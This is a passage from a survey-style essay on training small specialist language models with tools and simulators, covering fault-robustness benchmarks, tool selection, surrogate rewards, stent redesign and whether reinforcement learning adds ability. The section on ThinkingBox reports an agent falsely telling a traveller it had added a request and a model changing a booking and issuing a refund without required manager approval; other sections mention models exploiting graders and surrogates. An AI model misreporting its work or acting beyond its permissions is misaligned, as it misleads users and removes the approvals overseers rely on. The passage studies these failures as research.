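Local search also doesn't expose a model to the outages and usage limits of a commercial service, so the model gets no practice in dealing with them. *AgentRobustBench* measures how much such problems matter by deliberately applying 22 kinds of tool fault to 199 tasks that each need a tool call. The faults are all based on reported failures in real software or on published research.

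Some faults change only the text, for example by adding typos to the user's request. Others add a second tool that is easy to confuse with the right one. A third group makes the tool descriptions misleading, so a tool with "Fast" in its name may be the slower choice. The rest occur while the tool is running, when the model's first call always fails with a timeout, a server error, a refused login, a usage limit, a malformed reply or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The model then has one turn to recover, and passes if it makes the right call.

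Typing errors and rewording lowered every model's score by less than 5 points on average. The other faults lowered scores much more. When the first call failed, LoopTool-8B, the 8-billion-parameter specialist from the opening section, lost 30 points, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a generalist from April 2025, lost 28. Misleading descriptions lowered their scores by 43 and 33 points respectively. The evaluation includes none of the leading generalists of 2026. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2026 without specialist training, lost 42 points when the first call failed, so a newer model is not necessarily more robust.

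Subtracting the average losses from the clean scores gives the accuracy under each type of fault:

| Model | No faults | First call fails | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 60.8% | 37.1% | 16.2% |
| Same, imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Same, reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 18.8% |
| Same, reinforcement learning on varied faults | 64.3% | 41.2% | 31.2% |
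| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 41.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 75.4% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 43.3% | 38.3% |

The first three rows show a risk in training a specialist only on tools that work. Imitation left the model's accuracy when tools worked almost unchanged but nearly destroyed its ability to recover from an error. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of data raised the score when tools worked by 3 points but lowered the score after a failed call by almost 5, a loss that a test without faults would have missed. The same recipe had this effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and, more weakly, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

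The 3-billion-parameter model trained on clean examples failed to recover 808 times across the six runtime faults. In 47% of these cases it made no second call, and often told the user that the tool had failed and suggested trying again later. In the rest it called a tool again but got the name or the arguments wrong.

### Training on varied faults

Robotics researchers have a standard remedy for differences between a simulator and the real world, called domain randomization. They vary the friction, masses and lighting in the simulator so widely that the real robot's conditions are likely to fall somewhere within the range. If ξ stands for one such set of conditions, training maximises

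$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta,\,\xi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

which is the average reward over attempts τ in many different versions of the environment, where one fixed version would otherwise be used.

*AgentRobustBench* applies this to tools. The training run in the table's fourth row replaced clean examples with 3,984 faulty ones, covering 16 kinds of fault, and kept the rest of the GRPO recipe the same. The model did as well as before on tests without faults, and its average accuracy on tests with faults rose from 40.4% to 46.3%. This closed about 60% of the gap to o4-mini, which scored 50.2%.

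The most surprising gain was in recovering from failed calls, because the training examples were fixed text in which no call could fail. The model failed to recover 702 times, down from 808. It gave up about 140 fewer times but made about 34 more wrong calls. Practice with confusing requests and tools seems to have made it more likely to try again.

Training on some faults gives limited help with others, and training on the fault itself helps more. When training included only altered text and confusable tools, accuracy with misleading descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions, it rose to 30.3%. The obvious next step is to train in an environment where calls actually fail.

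*AgentRobustBench* rewards persistence, perhaps too much. Repeating a call after a timeout is sensible, but after a refused login the best response may be to stop and tell the user, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

### New tools behind a familiar interface

Real software also changes as companies add tools and replace old ones. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a small model trained on one catalogue of tools can choose from another. This is the Meta and Carnegie Mellon study in which Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters beat Llama 4 Maverick.

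The model splits a request into steps. A retriever finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. For the request "book a flight from San Francisco to New York City and find a hotel", the right answer is a flight tool and a hotel tool. The whole answer counts as wrong if it leaves out a tool or includes an extra one.

Training rewards the plan and the choice separately. The reward for the plan is

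$$R = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

where *P* is the share of steps that lead to a needed tool, and *Q* is the share of needed tools found, with less credit for a tool that appears lower in the search results. Suppose the model plans three steps, for a flight, a hotel and the weather. The flight tool comes first in its list and the hotel tool second in its own. *P* is 2/3, *Q* is (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75 and the reward is 0.71. Dropping the needless weather step would raise it to 0.86. The choice of tool earns 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise.

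Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained to imitate examples that Maverick had written, yet they ended up outperforming it. This may be partly because Maverick was shown the correct tools when it planned the steps for those examples, but had to find them itself in the test.

The table gives success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model, which trained only on the first catalogue, and for the best of the methods that Zhou and colleagues tried with Maverick:

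| Test set | Untrained 8B | Trained 8B | Maverick, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3, the training catalogue | 20.5% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2, mostly new tools | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Most of what the model learned carried over to new catalogues, with training adding 21 points on the familiar one and 15 to 22 on the four new ones. SimuAgent, by contrast, kept only about a fifth of its gain when it moved from Simulink to Modelica and PSCAD. A model can choose a tool from its description with little knowledge of how the tool works inside, but it needs a lot of that knowledge to build a PSCAD model.

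The specialist's lead over Maverick is less secure than its gain from training. The lead shrinks from 11 points on the home test to 5 on ToolBench G2. On TaskBench, where tasks come from new fields and each need several tools, the specialist trails by 8 points. On CRAFT, the untrained Qwen model was already ahead of Maverick. The home test also favours the specialist, because Maverick helped to filter its lists of correct tools and the specialist learned from thousands of lists filtered in the same way.

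Maverick, from April 2025, is also a weak baseline by late-2026 standards, as its failures on NeutronGym suggest, and the main comparison includes no other generalist. Because the models only name tools and never run them, the study can't show whether they could handle a tool that fails.

### Rewarding the final state of the software

An agent can call the right tools and still leave the software in the wrong state, or report success when it has changed nothing. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that catches both errors by checking the records the agent leaves behind. The agent works in an isolated copy of company software, with a simulated user who answers its questions. In one run, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the special requests field was still empty. A reward based on the agent's reply would have counted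 this run as a success.

In another task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval for this change, but Qwen3.8-27B made it without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller so. Kundu and Milletari then gave the model 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, with rewards based on the final records. Afterwards, it did not change the booking or the payments in any of the 20 attempts.

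This one task can't show that the model had become more competent, since an agent that does nothing would also leave the booking alone. The result for the whole benchmark is better evidence. The model passed all 20 attempts on 107 of the 507 tasks (21%), up from 38 (7%). This measure is demanding, since a model with an independent 95% chance of success on each attempt would pass all 20 only 36% of the time.

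The model has 27 billion parameters, too many to count as small, and it was tested on the same kind of simulated software it was trained on. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the choice of reward than for transfer to a real booking system. The hotel task also shows why training for persistence alone would be risky, since an agent should try again after a timeout but stop when it lacks approval. A check of the final records can reward both behaviours, provided the training tasks include both situations.

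### What a copy has to get right

Copies of the web do not always work as well as Ai2's. In earlier research, agents trained on ready-made local collections often did worse than agents trained with live search. To find out why, Chen and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed only the collection. A collection that included pages returned by queries a model was likely to try gave better results than a fixed one such as Wikipedia. If a sensible query finds nothing because the collection is too small, the model may learn to avoid queries that would have worked on the real web.

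However, the search program used in training can be worse than the real one. Chen and colleagues found that training with a weaker retriever led to more persistent searching and higher accuracy on the live web than training with a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found a compatible result in tool selection. They trained their models with a simple keyword search, and when they replaced it with a retriever built for the tool catalogue, success rates rose at all three model sizes without retraining.

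So a model can still learn the right habits from a simulated tool that makes the task somewhat harder than the real one does. Making the task easier is riskier, as the models trained on tools that never failed show. The added difficulty must have a limit, though, because a model whose retriever never found the right page would have no successes to learn from.

Skills learned in a physical simulator are harder to carry over to the real world. A local copy of the web contains real pages, so a model reads the same text in training as it would online, but a flight simulator calculates everything from assumptions that may be wrong. For example, two of the rockets that Pak and colleagues launched seem to have had far more drag than usual. A specialist trained only with the usual values would always aim too low with such rockets, however many simulated flights it had made.

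Varying the drag widely during training would cover the values for real rockets, but it would not identify the value for a particular rocket. The model would have to choose a design that works tolerably well across the range, or learn to correct its design after a measured flight. Each correction would require another launch, so this would be slower than search, where an agent can correct a bad query in a second or two.

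## Redesigning parts when each simulation is expensive

An engineer may wait hours for a simulation to show that a part is badly shaped. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) allowed GPT-6 Astra to use 14 simulations, each taking about two hours, to improve a stent. The model reduced the strain in the metal by 32% with no training on the task. They did not test a small model, and training one in the usual way would take more than a hundred times as many simulations.

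### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

A stent is a metal scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. A balloon expands it from the inside, and the metal strains most at the crowns, the bends in its zigzag struts. This stent is magnesium, which tolerates less strain than the alloys in permanent stents. A design's score is the 90th percentile of the strain over 60 crowns, and lower is better. After expansion, the design must also be as wide inside as the original and have shortened no more, with small tolerances on both. It must also use no more metal than the original.

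The agent writes a file that can set about 1,650 values, from the width of all the struts to small bumps on the edge of a single crown. It made far fewer choices than that, since most of its designs used only two or three crown shapes and could be described with 27 to 40 numbers.

Before simulating a design, the agent can run a check that doesn't use up a simulation. The check builds the geometry and reports the volume of metal and any broken rules. The agent could make 60 checks and used 14, one for each design it simulated, so no file failed the check. It could also test designs against the rules beforehand in its own Python programs.

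### Three designs in the first round

The agent started with the results for the original design, including the strain at every point of the mesh. It analysed them with five Python programs, looked at one plot and checked three designs. Then it submitted all three with its reasons and predictions:

| Idea | Predicted score | Simulated score | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer legs between the crowns | 0.146 | 0.136 | Too narrow inside |
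| Wider crown tips and shorter legs | 0.148 | 0.167 | Shortens too much |
| Metal moved along the edges of each crown | 0.141 | 0.121 | Shortens too much |

The original scored 0.160, so the second design was worse than the original. The third was much better than the agent had predicted, and it exceeded the shortening limit by only 0.08 mm. Rebuilding the same design with a new mesh can change the measured shortening by more than that. Starostina and colleagues therefore also applied a looser limit that allows for this noise, under which 13 of the 14 designs were valid. In their tests, one design passed the stricter limit but failed it after a practically identical rebuild, so even a computationally demanding simulator can be unreliable for checking designs close to a limit.

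The thirteenth design scored 0.1085 and met every limit. Three quarters of the improvement came from the first round. By the fourth round, the agent's score predictions were off by less than the noise. The whole run took 35 hours and cost $19.44 in model calls.

Two further tests suggest that the agent needed both its general knowledge and the simulation results. When the prompt gave the same numbers but left out that they described a stent, the agent proposed a change that did not reduce the strain and made the stent shorten 66% more. In the other test, Starostina and colleagues swapped the results between crowns. The agent then predicted high strain in the wrong places, and its later corrections no longer targeted the crowns with the highest actual strain. They ran this test only a few times.

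### Tosca and other optimizers

Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part by moving points on its surface, had the same number of simulations. It improved the original design by 10% and then stopped making progress. When it started from an early GPT-6 Astra design that was 7.5% better than the original, it reached 20%. Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might get better results from Tosca with different settings.

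The stent experiment did not include a classical optimizer, because 14 trials are far too few to optimize 1,650 values. But an engineer would normally pick a few important dimensions first, and the stent has four obvious ones, such as strut width and leg length. An optimizer limited to those four would have been a useful baseline. On a simpler problem, a single crown with four values and 12 simulations, Bayesian optimization (which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one) reduced the strain by 9–15%. Large language models that used all their simulations reduced it by 10–22%, which is fairly close.

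The original stent is also a human design, but an openly published research design. A commercial stent might leave less room for improvement.

### Why the usual training does not fit

Ding and Do trained their neutron specialist for 220 updates. If each update used just one group of eight attempts, training would need 1,760 simulations:

| Simulator | Time per simulation | One at a time | Eight at a time |
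|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron guide | 33 milliseconds | 58 seconds | 7 seconds |
| A one-hour simulation | 1 hour | 73 days | 9 days |
| Stent, expansion only | 2.14 hours | 157 days | 20 days |
| Stent, full deployment | 17.1 hours | 3.4 years | 157 days |

Their actual run used eight groups per update, or 14,080 simulations. For the stent, that would take 3.4 years on one processor core. Running all 64 attempts in an update at once would cut the time to about 20 days. More computers could not shorten it further, because each update needs the results of the one before. Starostina and colleagues could rarely run even two simulations at once, because they shared their software licences with coworkers.

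The rocket specialist also needed thousands of simulations, and circuits take too much computation to simulate once they have many qubits. Once trained, a specialist might need very few simulations per part. The 4-billion-parameter amplifier specialist beat GPT-6 Astra when each had only four turns, but it was trained on a much faster simulator.

A small model also tends to start from worse designs than a generalist, as it did in the rocket study. When simulations take little compute, a small model can close this gap through practice. With only 14 simulations, the result depends mostly on what the model knows at the start.

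### Training crystal generators on a surrogate

One way to reduce simulation time is to train on a surrogate, a fast model fitted to the results of a slow simulator. For wing sections, *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe, 2025) reports drag errors of 0.37% to 2.0% at 8 to 1,000 times the speed of the standard program. *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Material Estimation in Food Fracture Simulation* (2026) describes a surrogate that is about 1.5 million times faster than its simulator. Fitting it for a problem with nine parameters took 2,000 simulator runs of 2.6 minutes each, or about 87 hours.

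For the stent, the 2,000 simulations needed to build a surrogate would take 178 days of computing, longer than the 1,760 simulations the surrogate would replace. But the 2,000 simulations are independent, so they could all run at once with enough computers and licences, and the surrogate could then be reused for any number of training runs. A stent surrogate might need many more than 2,000 simulations, though, because each design takes at least 27 numbers to describe.

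Materials scientists have already trained small language models this way. They want to know whether a proposed crystal is stable, meaning that no combination of known materials with the same overall composition has lower energy. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy from quantum mechanics, but doubling the number of atoms typically makes the calculation take eight times as long. For this reason, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (2025) uses a machine-learned approximation instead of DFT as the training reward.

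Xu, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *PLaID++*, did the same with Qwen2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on known crystals. It then generated thousands of new ones, which a surrogate sorted into stable, nearly stable and unstable. Next, they trained the model on pairs of crystals, making it more likely to generate the better one in each pair. After several rounds, the share of stable crystals had risen from 7.2% to 22.3%, according to a second surrogate not used in training. DFT calculations on 1,000 of the crystals gave a share of 19.1%. If the 7.2% estimate for the earlier model was correct, about four-fifths of the estimated gain was real.

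The training also exposed a problem that an exact simulator would not have solved. An earlier version of the model described each crystal by the coordinates of its atoms. Over three rounds, the share of its crystals that were stable rose from 10.4% to 15.9%, but the share that were stable, new and different from one another fell from 2.9% to 1.7%, because the model kept repeating the same few safe crystals. A text format based on symmetry, together with more randomness in generation, prevented this, and the second share reached 7.7% in the final model.

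*CrystalReasoner* (Wu, Falletta and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in under 40 GPU-hours, using a surrogate to supply the reward. Of the crystals the model generated, 3.7% were stable, unique and new, compared with 2.5% for the best earlier language-model method they reproduced. The same surrogate was used to calculate these scores, so the model may have learned to exploit the surrogate's errors. DFT did confirm which of four versions of the model was best. Neither crystal study tested a frontier generalist, so they show that a small model can be trained with a surrogate, but not that it matches a large one.

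### How a surrogate's errors reach the model

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still mislead a model in training. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that a simulator can be right 99% of the time but fail in one crucial situation, and that training will steer the model toward that situation.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation*, measured this effect in metal 3D printing, where the order in which a laser lays down its tracks affects how much the part warps. They fitted a surrogate to 552 detailed simulations and used it to train a small neural network, not a language model, to choose the order. On simulations held back for testing, the surrogate's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the simulated ones. On 32 designs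 the trained network chose, the correlation was 0.28, and none beat the best known design. Some of the drop is expected, because all 32 had high predicted scores, and designs with similar scores are harder to rank.

The clearest measurements of how a simulated environment affects a language model's training come from an online shop rather than an engineering simulator. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products that met a list of requirements. In one run it practised in the real test shop. In another, a second language model generated the shop's pages and judged whether the purchase had succeeded. After 120 updates, the model trained in the real shop succeeded on 65.0% of test tasks, compared with 51.5% for the model trained in the simulated one. The gap later narrowed to 7 percentage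 points. Ai2's research agent, by contrast, did no worse when trained on stored copies of real pages.

The surrogate also made more mistakes as the model trained on it. Between updates 30 and 75, the number of failed purchases it counted as successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while it still rarely counted successes as failures.

With GRPO, one wrong score affects the advantage of every attempt in the group. If one of eight attempts succeeds and the surrogate wrongly accepts a second, both get an advantage of +1.73. Correct scores would give +2.65 to the real success and −0.38 to the false one, so training encourages a failed attempt it should discourage. If the surrogate wrongly accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce any of the failed attempts.

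Mao and colleagues used this to decide which attempts to check in the real shop. They took a model trained on the surrogate and trained it for 45 more updates, checking a quarter of the groups. The model succeeded on 55.0% of 500 tasks when they chose the groups at random, and on 62.0% when they chose the groups whose advantages a check would probably change most. These are single runs, but the method makes sense for expensive simulators too.

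This approach would still take too much computation for the stent. The checks covered 1,440 attempts, about a hundred times as many as the stent agent was allowed, and the program that chose the groups had learned from another 13,248 real results. A simpler rule, which picked the groups with the most varied surrogate scores, needed no such data and reached 58.6%.

Another remedy is to keep updating the surrogate with the model's current designs. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) compares two surrogates of a heated fluid. The surrogate fitted to random actions could not predict the flow patterns that appeared as control improved, so training stalled. The one fitted to the controller's own actions was less accurate at first but gave better results later. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate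 Models* (2026) suggests using a surrogate for the first stage of training and the full simulator for the last.

### What a cheaper stent simulation misses

Engineers can also simplify the simulator by using a coarser mesh or leaving out some of the physics. The two-hour stent simulation already leaves out crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon before use. A full simulation with crimping and damage takes 17 to 39 hours.

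One of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs was about 25% better than the original in the short simulation and 14% better in the full one. Damage at its worst spot fell by 63%. But the design needed about 16% more force to crimp, neighbouring crown tips touched when it was fully crimped, and damage above the critical level spread through slightly more of the metal. The short simulation cannot penalise a design for touching tips, so a specialist trained on it might learn to make the tips larger until the stent could no longer be crimped properly. The 32% design has not yet been confirmed in the full simulation.

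A coarse mesh can mislead an optimizer too. On a plate with a hole, Tosca's design had a sharp step in its edge that the coarse mesh could not resolve. The mesh understated the peak stress by 13%, compared with 4–10% for the language models' smoother designs. Accurate physics does not remove every loophole either, since four of Ding and Do's own task designs failed their tests without a model.

### Practising on cheaper problems

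A small model could instead practise on related problems that take little compute to simulate. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) takes this approach with mechanics questions, accepting any answer within 5% of the simulated value. It also describes a problem about a block on a movable wedge where a model can treat the two as a single object and still get the right number, so training would reward a mistake that matters in other problems.

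For stents, the single-crown problem is an obvious candidate for training a small model, because each simulation takes only one or two minutes. At 90 seconds each, 1,760 simulations would take 44 hours one at a time, or under six hours eight at a time. The trained model could then try to redesign the whole stent with the same 14 simulations that GPT-6 Astra had. However, the training may not carry over, because the simulated crown is flat, has only four values and uses a different material, and most of SimuAgent's gain did not carry over to other engineering tools. Nobody seems to have tried this with a small model on a part as complex as the stent.

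## What the cases share and where they differ

All the main cases compare a specialist model with a named generalist, except stent redesign, for which nobody seems to have trained a specialist. In the table, "same tools and simulator calls" describes the test and excludes simulations used in training. The rocket case is an exception because its training and testing were one process.

| Case | Specialist | Generalist | Same tools and simulator calls? | Held-out test problems? | No-model baseline? | Who won |
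|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA cloning and literature questions | 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Same tools, but the specialist also voted over many attempts | Yes, same question types | No | Specialist, by a few points at most |
| Rockets | 7B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | No, thousands of simulations against 10 to 30 | No | No | Specialist |
| Neutron guides | 8B | Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Yes, ten turns each | Yes, with longer guides | Yes | Generalist |
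| Equation solvers | 3B, 7B and 14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Yes, neither could run its code | New cases of familiar equations | No | Specialist |
| Quantum circuits | 4B | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Yes, apparently no simulator for either | Yes, same kinds of problem | Yes | Specialist, but the baseline did better |
| Simulink models | 7B | GPT-4o (November 2024) | No, different tools and text format | Yes | No | Tie |
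| Amplifier circuits | 4B | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Yes, four or eight turns each | Yes, including new circuits | Yes | Specialist with four turns, generalist with eight |
| Web research | 4B | Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | Unclear | Yes | No | Generalist, by under a point |
| Stent | None | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not applicable | No, a single part | Yes | Generalist, over the baseline |

The specialists' clearest wins came against generalists from 2025 that either had far fewer attempts or had to answer without seeing a simulation. When both models could see results and the generalist was from 2026, the generalist usually did better. The table can't fully separate the effects of newer generalists and feedback, but feedback seems to matter in its own right, since extra turns were enough to put GPT-6 Astra ahead on familiar amplifier circuits. The specialist that wrote OrcaFlex programs beat ChatGPT-6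 Sol, another recent generalist, when neither could run anything.

Ding and Do call the equation solvers the work closest to theirs, but note that the comparison with frontier models came out the opposite way. Both groups used GRPO with validity checks followed by a continuous physics score, so the training probably doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 could measure a neutron beam and correct its design over ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is nine months older, had to write each program in a single attempt and guess conventions that the specialist had learned from examples.

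### Five premises

The argument for specialists has five premises:

1. The small model sometimes produces an attempt worth scoring.
2. Feedback is cheap and graded enough to learn from.
3. The score tracks the real goal.
4. Later tasks resemble the training tasks.
5. The generalist has not already mastered the task.

A specialist can still close much of the gap if the generalist has mastered the task, but it can't win.

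### Attempts worth scoring

A model can't learn from a tool call it never makes. In *Tool-Integrated RLOO and Pass@K*, a Stanford student project, Flores, Xiao and Xu gave a calculator to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, smaller than any model in the table. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target number. It almost never wrote the tags that call the calculator, so reinforcement learning had almost no calculator calls to reward.

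Training the model to imitate correctly formatted examples fixed this, and it then used the calculator every time. But it solved only 12% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 28.5% for the original model without a calculator. It had learned to write valid calls, but its expressions usually didn't evaluate to the target. Training on up to four different solutions per problem raised the score to 22%. These results come from single runs on about 50 test problems.

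The untrained equation solvers with 3 and 7 billion parameters had the same problem, since none of their programs succeeded. Cai and colleagues also solved it with imitation. The neutron model started in a better position because its designs always ran, so the reward could rank even the unsuccessful ones.

### Feedback that is cheap and graded enough

This premise failed for the neutron specialist when its reward became pass/fail. It also fails for the stent and large quantum circuits, where the simulations would take too much computation.

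Differences in partial credit can also be too small for a model to learn from. Ding and Do discard any group of attempts whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001. Suppose all eight designs in a group miss their target by between 50% and 51%. Their rewards then run from 0.7745 to 0.7750, so the model learns nothing from the group, even though some designs are slightly better than others. A threshold like this prevents GRPO from magnifying trivial differences, but the reward then has to rise steeply enough at the untrained model's level of performance for its attempts to pass the threshold.

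Training can fail even with a good reward. One of Ding and Do's pooled runs collapsed when only the random seed changed. None of the five premises covers this failure, so the argument needs a sixth premise, that the training method works reliably.

### A score that tracks the goal

Most of the worst surprises came from scores that a model could raise without doing the intended job. A rule that copied two numbers from the prompt scored nearly as well as the first neutron-guide specialist, leaked beams counted as signal, and the network that planned laser tracks exploited errors in its surrogate model.

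A grader can also reject correct work. An early NeutronGym grader identified the detector by the number of neutrons it recorded, so it sometimes graded an extra monitor that a model had added for its own checks. Correct instruments from two models failed as a result. The perfect quantum circuit that differs from its reference is a similar case, and the Darcy flow programs that placed the boundary differently from the hidden solution probably are too. These errors are easy to miss when the specialist wins, because only the specialist has been trained to fit the grader's quirks.

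In the rocket study, the reward does not match the prompt's definition of a safe landing. The prompt printed by Simonds requires a landing below 5 m/s, but the score falls evenly as landing speed rises from 0 to 25 m/s. On the altitude task, a rocket that hits the ground at 10 m/s therefore scores only 3 points less than one that lands just under 5 m/s. Simonds chose the weights by judgement, to resemble competition rules. The specialist led the human by 3.41 points on the altitude task, so a different weight for safety could have put the human ahead.

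### Later tasks that resemble the training tasks

Dividing the gain on new tasks by the gain on the familiar test gives one measure of how well skills carry over. For instance, training raised the neutron model's score by 65.4 points on the main test and by 28 points on problems outside the training ranges, so the second gain was 43% of the first.

| Specialist | Moved to | Share of the gain that remained |
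|---|---|---|
| Tool choice, 8B | Four other tool catalogues | 70% or more |
| Neutron guides, 8B | Parameters outside the training ranges | 43% |
| Simulink, 7B | Modelica and PSCAD | 21–22% |
| Equation solvers, 7B | Ten new equations | 15% |

The new tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages allow only a rough comparison, but the skill that depends least on a tool's inner workings carried over best. Training only on tools that never failed also did not prepare models for failed calls, which were unlike anything they had practised. The rocket specialist has no figure for new tasks because Simonds tested it on the problem it trained on.

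### A generalist that has not mastered the task

This premise fails for neutron guides, where two low-priced general models solved nearly every problem. It has largely failed for the original LAB-Bench questions too. It held for rockets, equations and quantum circuits at the time of testing, but nobody seems to have repeated those tests with general models from late 2026.

Of the five premises, only this one can become false even if the specialist and its task stay the same. Making the task harder can sometimes make the premise true again, but the generalists solved the neutron-guide problems so consistently that a tighter tolerance would probably not be enough.

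Comparing a specialised model only with a general one also leaves out ordinary software, which beat the model specialised for quantum tasks. Training a language model makes sense only if no simpler program already does the job.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes small models succeed more often. It is harder to tell whether they learn anything new from it, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks incapable of solving it in a normal test.

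In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds ability. They sampled many answers per problem from a model before and after training, with the same prompt and settings. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems the original doesn't solve even with hundreds of attempts.

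They found the reverse in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of one mathematics benchmark than its trained version. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

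Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve the first problem 80% of the time and never solve the second, because most of the rewards came from the first.

| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 40% |
| 14 attempts | 51% | 50% |
| 128 attempts | 99.9% | 50% |

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. The original models would also have been fairly likely to write the answers that the trained models gave. Changing the algorithm hardly mattered, since six reinforcement learning methods all remained more than 40 points below what the original could reach in 256 attempts. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter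 model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger and stronger reasoning model, did better than its original at every number of attempts.

One reply is that users need reliability, and an engineer would much rather have a model that succeeds 40% of the time than 5%. This is persuasive when simulations are slow, but an engineer with a fast simulator can simply retry. Simulating 256 neutron guides takes about eight seconds, so in light of Yue and colleagues' result, the untrained small model should also be tested with hundreds of attempts. Ding and Do did not run this baseline on guide match. Cai and colleagues gave the untrained equation solvers eight attempts, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.19, far below the 0.89 it reached on its first attempt after training. But that training included imitation, which could have supplied methods the untrained model lacked.

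Another reply is that the original experiments used single answers without tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of interaction with an environment may be one cause of their result. Flores and colleagues tried to test this with their calculator. Without the tool, reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt score from 30% to 50% but pass@16 only from 68% to 72%, which fits the original finding. With the tool, pass@16 rose from 52% to 60% because the model imitated more varied solutions. The model was tiny and the reinforcement learning runs lasted only 50 steps, so this is weak evidence about larger models using simulators.

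The ten new equations offer a better test, because nobody trained the models on them. The table counts an equation as solved if at least one of eight programs succeeded on at least one test case:

| Model | Solved after imitation | Solved after reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7B | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 14B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Reinforcement learning changed which equations the models could solve much more than how many. The 14-billion-parameter model gained two equations, both of which it had solved before any training, so for that model reinforcement learning partly restored what imitation had removed. The 7-billion-parameter model gained three equations that neither the original nor the imitation-trained version had solved, which looks more like new ability. But a program type that succeeds 31% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing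 eight times in a row. Cai and colleagues would have needed roughly 256 failures to rule out a success rate above about 1%.

The evidence from the other cases is mixed. The crystal generator that kept repeating a few safe crystals had narrowed in the way Yue and colleagues describe. The quantum specialist had not narrowed. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised its share of high-quality circuits by 3.6 points with ten attempts and 2.1 points with one, though both differences could be chance. The question is still open, and the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues.

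The narrow claim about specialists holds even if Yue and colleagues are right, because a model can close a gap in pass@1 just by succeeding more reliably. But their result implies a limit to what reinforcement learning can fix. If a small model fails at a tool several hundred times, more reinforcement learning with the same reward is unlikely to help, and the researchers should first look for examples it can imitate or an easier version of the task.

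### Should the generalist get the same feedback?

The neutron specialist learned from 14,080 scored actions before its test, while the generalists had no such practice. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between two finished models, but it is weaker evidence that small models learn the task better, because a generalist can also learn from practice without changing its weights.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this by improving the prompt. The method runs a model on a few training problems, then gives a language model the current prompt, the full record of each attempt, the scores and any error messages, and asks it to revise the prompt. If the revised prompt does better on the same problems, the method scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. The next revision starts from a prompt that is the best in the pool on at least one problem, so a prompt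 can be chosen even if its average score is poor.

GRPO reduces each attempt to one number, whereas GEPA can use the reason for a failure. If an error message names a misspelled parameter, GEPA can add a line about it to the next prompt after a single attempt. With GRPO, the model would have to make the mistake many times, and sometimes avoid it, before its weights changed much.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, the model that Ding and Do trained:

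| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
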